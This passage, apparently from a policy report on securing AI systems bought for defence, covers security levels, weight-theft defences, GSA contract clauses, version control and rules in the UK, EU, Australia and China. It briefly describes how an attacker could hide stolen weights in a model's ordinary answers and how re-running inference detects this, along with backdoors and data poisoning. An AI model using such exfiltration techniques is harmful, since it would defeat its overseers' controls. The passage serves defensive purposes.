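The levels let a buyer specify the attacker a system must withstand, instead of asking for "strong security". But they are based mainly on the judgement of 32 interviewed experts, who sometimes disagreed significantly, and on published accounts of past attacks. They also cover only theft, so a laboratory could reach a high level and still train on poisoned data.

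Recent work has concentrated on Level 5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of detailed requirements, written for a non-profit task force with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connections, in which the machines that use the weights directly sit in even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. They want developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

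RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and says organisations can build Level 5 facilities today with proven technology. Both views may be right, because RAND's design only runs finished models, with fixed software and few connections. Thiergart and colleagues also want to train models and do research, which needs a constant supply of new code and data that might contain an attack. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about what engineers could build, not a tested facility.

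Official standards are at an earlier stage. At a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) heard presentations on the Level 5 draft, a RAND standard for Level 3 and a framework from CAISI. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on AI data centres, but the guidance leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

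### What the strictest tier of section 1513 would mean

In section 1513, Congress required the strictest tier to give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", rather than using RAND's levels. The Department has not published a framework that explains what counts as similar, and national security systems vary widely, from unclassified equipment inside a weapon to Top Secret networks.

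Thiergart and colleagues plan to base their standard on Impact Level 6, the Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold Secret information. Those requirements incorporate CNSSI 1253, the government's instruction on choosing security controls for national security systems. The draft also draws on the construction rules for rooms where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence. A contractor in the strictest tier should therefore probably plan for cleared staff, a separate network, accredited rooms and government-approved encryption.

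Level 5 would be stricter than the usual government rules in some ways and weaker in others. The draft requires physically protected cables for all traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a secure area, whereas those rules require them only for unencrypted traffic. But it replaces government clearances with a company's own vetting and lets the company's security chief approve the secure rooms. A defence contractor may have access to government clearances and NSA-certified encryption devices.

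The requirement is hardest to apply to a commercial model. The Department might run a leading model in an isolated facility while the developer serves the same model to millions of customers over the internet. A thief who wanted the weights would go after the commercial copy. The isolated facility would still protect the Department's prompts and any fine-tuning, but it would do little to keep the model itself secret unless the developer protected every other copy equally well. That would be expensive, and Congress told the Department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Strict protection may therefore be more useful for models made only for defence.

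### The main measures and what they cost

#### Fewer people and machines with access

RAND notes that most uses of a model do not need flexible access to the whole file of weights, so most staff can work through an interface that returns answers but cannot export the weights. A developer can also keep fewer copies of the weights and let only approved programs run on the machines that hold them.

These protections slow work down. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so an engineer could not just try a change to see what happens. Staff would have to test and sign every program before it ran there.

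#### Limits on outgoing data

Leading models are so large that a slow connection can protect them. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If hardware limited the link to one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months, but the link could carry roughly 20,000 words of answers a second. The limit works even if nobody notices the thief, although it may not leave enough capacity for images or video. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests separating the machines that hold the weights from those that assemble images, sound and text for users, so that only the core model's output has to pass through the slow link.

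Limiting outgoing data is much less effective for small models. An eight-billion-weight model, compressed to four bits per weight, could be sent over the one-megabit-per-second link in about nine hours. The limit also does little to protect methods, which may fit in a single message.

A thief who controls the machine could also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for example through the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes detecting this by running the same question on a second machine. A language model chooses each word partly at random, but the second machine can repeat the same random choices if it uses the same starting number. It can then flag answers that the real model would have been unlikely to give. The check needs extra computing power, and small differences between chips complicate the comparison.

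#### Encryption during use

Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so the host's administrators, or an intruder with their passwords, cannot read them.

Current chips do not meet the requirements of Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that manufacturers do not claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Chipmakers have to design better features into a chip years before anyone can buy it.

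#### Two-person approval

A system can require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights, for example by splitting an encryption key between them. This stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen password. Applying the same rule to replacing a model also helps against sabotage. Two people can still conspire, and the organisation needs enough trusted staff to cover nights and holidays.

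#### Staff vetting

Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at every level complete a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. Staff are rechecked every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Those at higher levels must also report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. Both rules are directly relevant to what Ding allegedly hid from Google.

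Private companies can use only sources they can lawfully access, and the draft acknowledges that this may not be enough against a state. Strict rules may also drive away researchers. At the highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect limits on remote work, travel and communication.

#### Isolated facilities

The most secure rooms in the Level 5 draft have shielded walls, no wireless devices and double doors that stop one person from following another inside. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Developers cannot add these protections quickly, so they have to plan buildings years ahead. Each weight enclave must also stay in one building, which could make it impractical to train a single model across several sites.

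Isolation also conflicts with Hegseth's target of making new commercial models available within 30 days. The fixed software in RAND's design makes the facility easier to secure but harder to update. The Department will probably need to accept older models in its most secure facilities, or spend much more on checking new ones quickly.

#### Which measure answers which route

| Measure | Routes it mainly answers | What can get past it |
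|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and machines with access | Network intrusion, insiders, support staff | Someone who still has access |
| Limits on outgoing data | Network intrusion, insiders copying large files | Small models, methods and drives carried out by hand |
| Encryption during use | The host, support staff, some physical attacks | Approved software that leaks data, advanced physical attacks |
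| Two-person approval | Lone insiders, stolen passwords | Two people working together |
| Staff vetting | Insiders, support staff | A person recruited between checks |
| Isolated facilities | Network intrusion, physical access | Trusted staff, attacks hidden in imported data |
| Account checks and query limits | Model extraction | Many accounts that each look normal |

Monitoring supports all these measures, but methods used in ordinary offices may not keep up with the volume of data that AI systems move, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because lost computing time is expensive.

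### What an open-weight model still needs

RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once its developer has released it to the public. The maintenance assistant's base model is public, so a secure enclave for its weights would waste money. The contractor still has to stop anyone from altering its copy.

The fine-tuned weights are not public. An enemy who stole them might be able to recover repair records or find inputs that make the assistant fail. The contractor should encrypt the weights, limit who can copy them and require two people to approve any replacement.

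The contractor also needs to know where everything staff type into the assistant ends up. Mondaq notes that a customer's data can appear in prompts, outputs, logs and the technical records a service sends to its provider. A provider that promises not to train on the data may still store them. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, so a dishonest reseller could sell a defence customer's conversations without breaking into any system.

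A practical plan for the assistant would be to:

- keep prompts, answers and logs inside the system that the Department has authorised, and turn off any reports that the software sends elsewhere
- let the assistant search only the records that the person asking is allowed to see
- limit how many records one person can retrieve in a day, since a single question could otherwise list every vehicle awaiting brakes
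- give support engineers invented records when they need to reproduce a fault
- encrypt the logs and require two people to approve a bulk export

The contractor also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Deleting them quickly leaves less to steal, but investigators may need them months later to find out whether someone triggered a backdoor or stole data. The contractor could keep the full logs for a period agreed with the Department, then delete everything except the time, user and model version. A spy who stole these shorter records could still learn when a depot was busy, but not which vehicles were out of action.

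## Contract terms, monitoring and incident reports

The contractor's plan to protect prompts, keep logs and control who can replace the model is voluntary until someone writes it into a contract. The Department can then withhold payment, suspend the system or end the contract if the contractor ignores the plan. Enforcement is harder further down the supply chain, because the Department usually has a contract only with the prime contractor.

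### Who answers for what

| Party | What it controls in the maintenance assistant | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Program office | The requirements, which a contracting officer turns into contract terms | The Department's leadership |
| Authorizing official | Whether the system may operate, and on what conditions | The Department's leadership |
| Prime contractor | The finished assistant, including its subcontractors' work | The Department, under the contract |
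| Host | The machines and the copy of the model that runs on them | The prime contractor, under the subcontract |
| Developer of the base model | The original weights | Nobody in this chain, because it only published a file |

The authorizing official can stop the assistant from operating but cannot make the contractor repair it for free. Whether the contractor must do so depends on the contract, which only a contracting officer can change. A program office that forgets to ask for notice of model updates in the contract may therefore have to pay extra to add this requirement later.

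If a backdoor in the base model caused vehicles to go out with faulty brakes, the Department could pursue the contractor. The contractor would probably have no claim against the developer, because open-weight licences usually disclaim responsibility for how the model behaves. A contractor that does not want to carry this risk alone can pay a developer to accept security duties in a contract.

Congress tried to make the Department's own checks more consistent through Section 1533 of the 2026 act, which directs the Secretary of Defense to create a team from different parts of the Department to assess and oversee AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team must develop a Department-wide framework for assessing AI, with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and checks against the Department's ethical principles. By December 2026, no framework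 was publicly known, and neither were the team's members or the models it had assessed. Program offices therefore still have to write their own acceptance tests.

### The GSA clause as an example

There is no published AI security clause for defence contractors, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has issued one for large language models. Clause 552.239-7001, issued on 28 September 2026, took effect on 19 October. It governs GSA's purchases, so a contract that the Department of Defense signs directly would not normally include it.

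The GSA clause could still apply to some defence work. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, such as the Federal Supply Schedule. Other agencies can place orders under those contracts, so a defence office that ordered the maintenance assistant this way might find the clause in its order.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its published regulations and plans a formal rulemaking later. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) also allows contracting officers to add new GSA terms to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something of value in return.

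#### When the clause applies

The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of the system the government is buying and government data will go directly into the model or come out of it. The June draft covered any contract in which a language model would process government data. Mondaq (2026) notes that this could have included contractors whose systems handled such data only incidentally.

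The maintenance assistant would meet both parts of the final test. The engineers' coding assistant would not, because the contractor uses it internally and the government neither receives nor accesses it. The clause would therefore be removed automatically from the contract, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. Other duties would still apply, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, so engineers still could not paste restricted records into the tool.

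The test leaves out AI that does not use a language model. The software a drone uses to recognise vehicles could need far more protection from sabotage than a chatbot does, so the Department could not copy GSA's scope unchanged.

#### Flow-down to subcontractors

In June, GSA proposed separate sets of duties for model developers, system operators, integrators and service providers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. For example, the developer of the maintenance assistant's base model put a file on a public website and may not know that the contractor exists, let alone want to sign its terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

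GSA largely accepted this argument. Contractors must now pass on the relevant duties to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that those subcontractors handle government data. The host is covered because it stores the repair records. The base model's developer never sees those records, so the duties do not seem to apply to it.

Contractors also do not have to pass on requirements about origin or foreign control to developers of fully open models, whose training data, code and weights are all public. This exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. The distinction makes some sense for security, since outsiders can search public training data for poisoning. It probably matters little for the assistant's base model, because a developer that handles no government data is not a subcontractor under the clause.

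The contractor remains responsible for the whole system. It must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, and it can show that it did so with their signed statements, its own records and existing security audits. This standard is realistic for a company that cannot inspect its supplier's network, but the contractor should still test what it can and reserve the right to inspect the host's records.

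#### From a ban on foreign components to a preference

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft sent to industry in March, would have banned all foreign AI, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". GSA did not define a component, so the ban, read literally, could have excluded an American model because it ran on chips made in Taiwan or used a code library from a German company.

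The draft drew heavy criticism, and in June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of language models from US-incorporated companies, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. MeriTalk reports that the final clause also requires contractors to "maximize" the use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected against foreign government control or forced disclosure of government data.

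The preference is workable, whereas a total ban would have been simple to state but nearly impossible to obey. However, the preference is hard to enforce because nobody has said how much effort contractors must make to follow it. A contracting officer could ask why a contractor chose a foreign model but would have no clear threshold for rejecting the answer. For defence work, the separate ban on DeepSeek still applies, whatever a GSA clause allows.

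#### Changes made for foreign governments

Contractors must also disclose, after reasonable enquiries, whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The March draft was broader. It covered changes made to comply with any non-federal or commercial rules, and gave contractors 30 days after award to report them.

A disclosed change is not evidence of sabotage, since a developer may have altered its model to comply with European privacy law. But even a change with no hostile purpose is worth testing, because it may have unintended effects. CrowdStrike suspected that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules had accidentally made some of the code it writes less secure. The contracting officer should ask what changed and whether the government will receive the altered version.

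A contractor that integrates another developer's model can report only what it finds or what the developer admits, so a duty to report will not reveal a change that the developer hides and the contractor misses.

#### Limits on using government data

The clause prohibits contractors from training or improving models with government data unless the contract expressly allows it. For the maintenance assistant, the contract would have to authorise fine-tuning on the 50,000 repair records. The contractor could not also use the records to improve a product for a commercial trucking company, because the company's staff might be able to extract details of military vehicles from the product.

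GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works. Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes logs and metadata from its definition of the model's outputs. The contract should therefore state that logs revealing military activity get the same protection as outputs.

When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and anything custom-made from it, including fine-tuned weights, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion could destroy evidence of a past attack, so the parties should decide in advance what investigators may need.

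#### The 72-hour reports

Two separate events start a 72-hour clock. The first is a material violation of the clause, such as sending repair records to a host the contract does not allow. The clock starts when the contractor actually knows about the violation.

The second is a security incident that affects the language model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must report it as soon as possible, and within 72 hours of discovery, on a form from the cyber defence agency CISA. The contractor must then give daily updates until the incident is over and preserve the evidence for 90 days.

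The word "integrity" matters most for sabotage. Government data include the model's answers, so an attack that changed those answers would arguably count as an incident even if the attacker stole nothing.

In June GSA proposed requiring reports on any incident affecting any company that handled government data, even if the incident did not involve the model. The final clause drops this requirement. It also accepts a report made under FedRAMP or another federal scheme, if the contracting officer receives it at the same time and it contains substantially the same information. This avoids duplicate paperwork without withholding anything from the government.

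#### Remedies and remaining objections

GSA can run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. More broadly, GSA's *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) lets contracting officers remove products, decline to extend a contract, or cancel it when GSA cannot reduce a supply chain risk.

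The clause overrides a supplier's ordinary commercial terms. Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting, because many AI companies had hoped to sell to the government on those terms. The override clearly improves security, because standard terms often let a provider change a hosted model whenever it likes. But the clause does not bind a developer that has not signed anything, so the contractor still needs its own agreement with that developer.

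*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many improvements in the final text but said parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that GSA can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term. A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had used the feedback to clarify duties and reduce duplicated work. The changes to scope, flow-down and foreign components support that claim, but GSA conceded much less on commercial terms.

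### Control after delivery

#### Why each version needs its own approval

An updated model is a different mathematical function, even if it keeps the same name. Two versions of the assistant could each answer 940 of 1,000 test questions correctly even if the new one fixed 30 old mistakes and made 30 new ones, perhaps all about brakes. The equal scores would not show that the advice on brakes had changed, and nobody would have approved the new advice.

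Evidence about backdoors does not carry over to the updated model either, because a scan of the old weights cannot detect a trigger that someone added during the update. Changes to the template, filters or compression can also alter behaviour, so an approval should list all of these and the hash of every file.

#### Freezing a version and getting notice of changes

The contractor can keep the assistant unchanged by letting the host's machines load only files whose hashes are on an approved list. Customers of a hosted commercial model cannot check its files. They can ask the provider for a dated version and a promise not to alter it, but the provider will eventually withdraw that version.

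GSA's clause sets different deadlines for different changes:

- 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the language model
- five business days to tell the government after a provider announces that it is withdrawing a model
- seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety limits or makes the answers worse or more biased

The five-day deadline applies only to notifying the government of the withdrawal. According to Legal 500, the contractor must also make its best efforts to provide access to the successor model. The March draft called for contractors to use reasonable effort to provide the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor versions). A defence contract could adopt these periods and require the old version to stay available until the authorizing official has approved the new one.

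A frozen version keeps its known weaknesses. The contract should let the host install urgent security fixes to the surrounding software without the full notice period, but require it to report each fix immediately and retest the assistant.

#### Repeat testing and monitoring

Before each update, engineers should give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one. If an update changes 2% of answers, a random set of 150 questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it changes only 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 questions. Because random samples can easily miss rare changes, engineers should add extra questions on brakes, steering and other dangerous faults.

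Engineers can run the same tests every day on the live system to detect an unannounced change. Some models vary their answers at random, so engineers should turn this variation off for the test or repeat each question several times.

Staff behaviour is another useful signal. Suppose mechanics normally reject 4% of the assistant's recommendations, or about eight in every 200. If nothing had changed, the chance of them rejecting 16 or more out of 200 would be less than 1%. A rise like that could mean that the model has changed or that the depot has received a new kind of vehicle, so the cause should be investigated before anyone is accused.

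Logs let investigators work out which answers an altered model gave. Each entry should record the time, the question, the documents the assistant searched, the answer, any action it took and the hash of the model in use. GSA similarly requires systems that search for information or act in several steps to provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps they record, but it does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

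#### A safe fallback

The contractor should keep the last approved release ready to run, including its templates, settings and software, and practise switching back to it, because an old model may not work with new software.

An older release will not help if the fault is in the base model that both versions share. The depot therefore also needs a way to schedule repairs without the assistant, even if that is only a spreadsheet and an experienced supervisor.

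### A reporting programme for AI incidents

The House version of the 2027 authorization bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department of Defense. According to MeriTalk, the Department would use it to identify, track, analyse and fix problems that arise when it develops, tests, buys or operates AI. The programme seems broad enough to cover faulty updates not caused by an enemy, which ordinary cyber incident rules may miss.

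The programme would be most useful if it used one user's report to warn others. If several bases ran assistants built on the same model, a report from the first base to find a fault could save the others from having to find it themselves.

Contractors have no duty to report under the programme because it is not law. The House has passed its bill, but no final act had been publicly reported at the time of writing.

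### An unannounced update to the maintenance assistant

At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the host replaces the assistant's compressed model, without telling anyone, with a more heavily rounded copy that needs fewer chips. The assistant begins to confuse two similar fault codes and recommends new brake pads for some vehicles that have leaking brake lines.

The contractor runs the same 300 questions every Wednesday. At 9 a.m. that Wednesday, nine answers have changed, and eight of them concern brakes on the same type of vehicle. The file on the host's machine also has a different hash from the approved file. The table shows what the contractor does next and what would change if the contract included GSA's clause.

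| When | Step | Defence contract with clause 7012 | With GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Host gives notice | Good practice, unless the subcontract requires it | Required 30 days ahead if the change is material |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Weekly test reveals the change | Good practice | Good practice |
| Wednesday, 9:20 a.m. | Contractor stops automatic orders and restores the approved release | Good practice, unless the authorization requires it | GSA could also suspend use |
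| Wednesday, 10 a.m. | Contractor saves both model files, logs and machine images | Required for 90 days if this is a cyber incident | Required for 90 days if this is a reportable incident |
| Wednesday, 11 a.m. | Contractor phones the program office, depot and authorizing official | Good practice | Notice required as soon as possible for a reportable incident |
| By Saturday, 9 a.m. | Contractor files a written report | Required for a cyber incident | Required for a reportable incident |
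| Every day until resolved | Contractor sends an update | Good practice | Required for a reportable incident |
| By the next Wednesday | Contractor reports that the change made the answers worse | Good practice | Required |
| Before the new copy enters service | Authorizing official reviews the test results | Required, unless the authorization already covers such changes | The same Department approval |

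By Friday the host still cannot explain the new file. The contractor does not know whether this is a cyber incident or a mistake, but an intruder could have replaced the file. The contractor should therefore report a suspected incident by Saturday morning and correct the report later if necessary. The 72-hour deadline includes weekends, so someone has to be available on Saturday.

On Monday the host finds a change record showing that one of its engineers made the copy. An intruder could have used the engineer's account, so the contractor asks the engineer to confirm the change in person. The contractor then repeats the rounding on the approved weights with the recorded settings and gets the same hash as the host's copy. This is strong evidence that the copy differs from the approved weights only by rounding.

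The assistant gave 212 recommendations between the update and its discovery. All of them are in the logs, and mechanics recheck every vehicle, starting with those already back on the road. No rule on AI requires this, but it is the most urgent part of the response and should begin on Wednesday, without waiting for the investigation.

The approved release has been running since Wednesday, and a person checks each order for parts. The contractor then makes its own compressed copy, tests it on 3,000 questions with extra ones about brakes, and sends the results to the authorizing official. Automatic orders resume two weeks after the fault began.

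Before then, the contractor amends the subcontract so that the host must give 30 days' notice of any change to the model and report unexplained changes within 24 hours. The contractor also sets the host's machines to reject any model file that is not on the approved list, and runs the 300 questions every morning. Under the old weekly test, if the host had made the change on a Wednesday afternoon, the faulty copy could have run for almost seven days.

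## Requirements in other countries

Suppose the contractor now offers the maintenance assistant to the armed forces of the United Kingdom, Australia and an EU member state. It can reuse its inventory and test results, but each government requires different proof and places the legal duty on different people. Britain has a detailed directive on defence AI, Australia bans named products, and the EU's AI law leaves purely military systems to its member states. China's suspicions about American chips are much like those Western governments have about Chinese models.

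### The United Kingdom

#### JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff

The UK Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication 936. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. All the ministry's staff, from researchers to end users, must apply it. Meeting the requirements "should be a shared endeavour" with suppliers, so a supplier is bound only by what the ministry writes into its contract.

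However, staff must make a supplier demonstrate its competence and explain why any third-party software, including open-source tools, has not undermined confidence in the AI. They must analyse AI-specific security risks, such as data poisoning, as early as practicable. They must also document the provenance of all training and test data, partly to ensure that nobody has planted vulnerabilities in them.

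Read literally, the last requirement would rule out the maintenance assistant, because nobody outside the developer knows what is in the base model's pretraining data. But if an AI system cannot meet a requirement, staff can tailor the requirement, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive's cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state". One British project team could therefore accept the assistant with a recorded justification while another refused it.

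JSP 936 is clearer than the American rules on two points. A model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and staff must consider whether combining the data requires a higher classification. It is still unclear in the United States whether weights trained on controlled unclassified information need the same protection as that information.

JSP 936 also requires separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. Where possible, staff should also collect these data separately. Separate collection would help against poisoning, because data from an unconnected depot probably would not contain false repair records planted in the contractor's data.

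The directive excludes common office tools when the risk from their output is low. It doesn't mention coding assistants, though it requires disclosure when a product was made with the help of AI. Its examples are documents and images, so it is uncertain whether the disclosure requirement covers code. The contractor should tell the ministry about its engineers' coding assistant anyway.

Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so anyone bidding now should check for a newer version.

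#### What binds the supplier

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the directive's duties to monitor and update models are not yet reflected in concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard intellectual property conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover model weights or training data. CSIS wants suppliers to disclose their base models, third-party components and the countries where their systems run. Until there is a standard clause, a project team that wants to know the base model has to ask for it in its own contract.

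The Defence AI Centre's handbook helps suppliers understand what evidence to prepare. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, it includes templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and describes system cards, which cover the risks of the whole system. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the centre has also launched a pilot platform where suppliers can test models against defence uses. CSIS says the platform still lacks permanent status.

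Contract terms are firmer for ordinary cyber security. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 05-138 sets controls at four levels, from 0 to 3, and the ministry assigns a level based on the contract's cyber risk. The American CMMC levels, by contrast, depend on the type of information a contractor handles. The ministry's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026), issued on 30 March, explains that the British controls apply to all of a supplier's business-critical operations.

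A supplier can prove compliance through the Defence Cyber Certification scheme, which opened in May 2025. The ministry may require a certificate, but it can also agree an improvement plan with a supplier that does not have one yet. A certificate normally covers only the legal entity that was assessed, so a British subsidiary's certificate may not cover its American parent company.

#### The AI security code and the ETSI standard

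The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers threats such as data poisoning and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release, and an organisation that uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify that choice in writing. It is realistic to ask the maintenance contractor for such a justification.

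The code is voluntary for everyone. The British government submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January and says it has 13 principles covering five stages, from design to the end of a system's life. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* records the government's promise to update the code to match the standard, so a supplier starting now should work from the ETSI text.

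Following the standard from ETSI, a European body, does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Estonian standards catalogue, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), does not link the standard to any directive or regulation. Suppliers have to follow the standard only if a customer's contract requires it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than the customer, and it covers private companies as well as armed forces. A maintenance assistant made only for a member state's army would fall outside the Act, and that army's ministry would set the security requirements.

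The word "exclusively" matters most for a product with civilian uses. There are three main cases:

- If the contractor sells the same assistant to an army and a bus company, the product falls under the Act and the contractor must comply. The army can still use it for military purposes, and that use stays excluded.
- If the contractor builds the assistant for the army and the army later lends it to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to the new use. The organisation putting it to that use has to make sure that it complies.
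- If the contractor builds it for bus companies and an army adopts it, the military use is excluded, even if the army changes nothing.

Systems covered by the Act do not necessarily face heavy duties, because the strictest ones apply to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in road traffic management. An assistant that ranks buses for repair might not qualify, but one that decided whether a bus was safe to drive would be harder to classify. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires suitable measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause errors. EU law can therefore require protection against poisoning for a civilian product but not for an army's version of it, because member states wanted to keep control of their own defence. An army could still require the same protection by copying Article 15 into its contracts.

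The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that puts such a model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-weight. The summary may show which web crawls and datasets the developer used, which could fill some gaps in the contractor's inventory, but it will not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents. The contractor should check the current consolidated text for when each duty starts to apply.

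### Australia

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal bodies to prevent the use of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and to remove any they already had. She cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to foreign government orders that conflict with Australian law, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Only bodies with national security or regulatory functions, including law enforcement, could seek an exemption, whereas the 2023 ban on TikTok had allowed exemptions for any legitimate business reason.

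The direction binds the heads of the bodies it covers, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. It covers nearly all federal departments and agencies, but not some public corporations, such as the broadcaster ABC and Australia Post.

#### Comparing the federal ban with Victoria's

The state of Victoria followed with its own ban, the *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services*. It relies on the federal finding of an "unacceptable level of security risk" and gives no separate evidence. Its scope is narrower than the federal ban's because it exempts open-source language models that run locally on a government system, provided that the entire codebase is available for inspection and suitable safeguards are in place.

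This exemption fits the federal government's stated reason for its ban better than the ban itself does. A DeepSeek model on a disconnected machine sends no data to China, but the federal direction has no published exception for that case. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* even describes the banned item as AI built on DeepSeek's open-source model, though that may be a loose description of the chatbot.

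Victoria's test is weak against sabotage, because reading a model's code does not reveal a backdoor in its weights. It is also hard to apply. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not all the data and code used to produce them, so a strict official could decide that the "entire codebase" is not available.

Victoria requires law enforcement and regulatory staff who need one of the apps to use a separate device with no access to official information, and to enter only public information. The US civilian order goes further than either Australian text by naming third-party products developed using DeepSeek.

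#### The deny list and vendor checks

Australia has since moved from separate bans to a general list. A direction of 22 October 2025 gave federal bodies until 31 October to remove everything on the deny list in the Commonwealth Technology Standard. The only public entries at the time were TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky. Later additions are also binding, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025), so the contractor has to keep checking the list. Foster's reasons had also widened to "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage".

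Under a 2024 direction, federal bodies must look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy or maintain technology, even if the supplier is not on any list, and report the risks. Since February 2026 they have also needed a policy on whether to share their risk assessments with one another. A contractor might therefore go through one assessment instead of several, though iTnews understood that each department could decide whether to take part.

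The framework behind these directions changes often. The current version adds training on the use of AI (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Release 2026 now available*, 2026).

### China

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits, and the US government had agreed weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. It cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

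Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued that chips should not have a "kill switch" because hackers could use it too. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, but customers cannot verify Nvidia's denial because they cannot inspect a chip's circuits themselves.

Later measures went well beyond the H20. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. Beijing also wants to build its own chip industry, so these orders are poor evidence that officials found anything wrong with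 Nvidia's products.

China's argument closely resembles the American case against DeepSeek. In both, a government fears that a rival state could force a company to plant something that tests might miss, and also has a commercial interest in excluding the product. China's fear had some basis in public proposals from Washington to put location trackers in chips. American lawmakers saw the trackers as a way to catch smugglers, but a chip's Chinese owner could see them as a backdoor.

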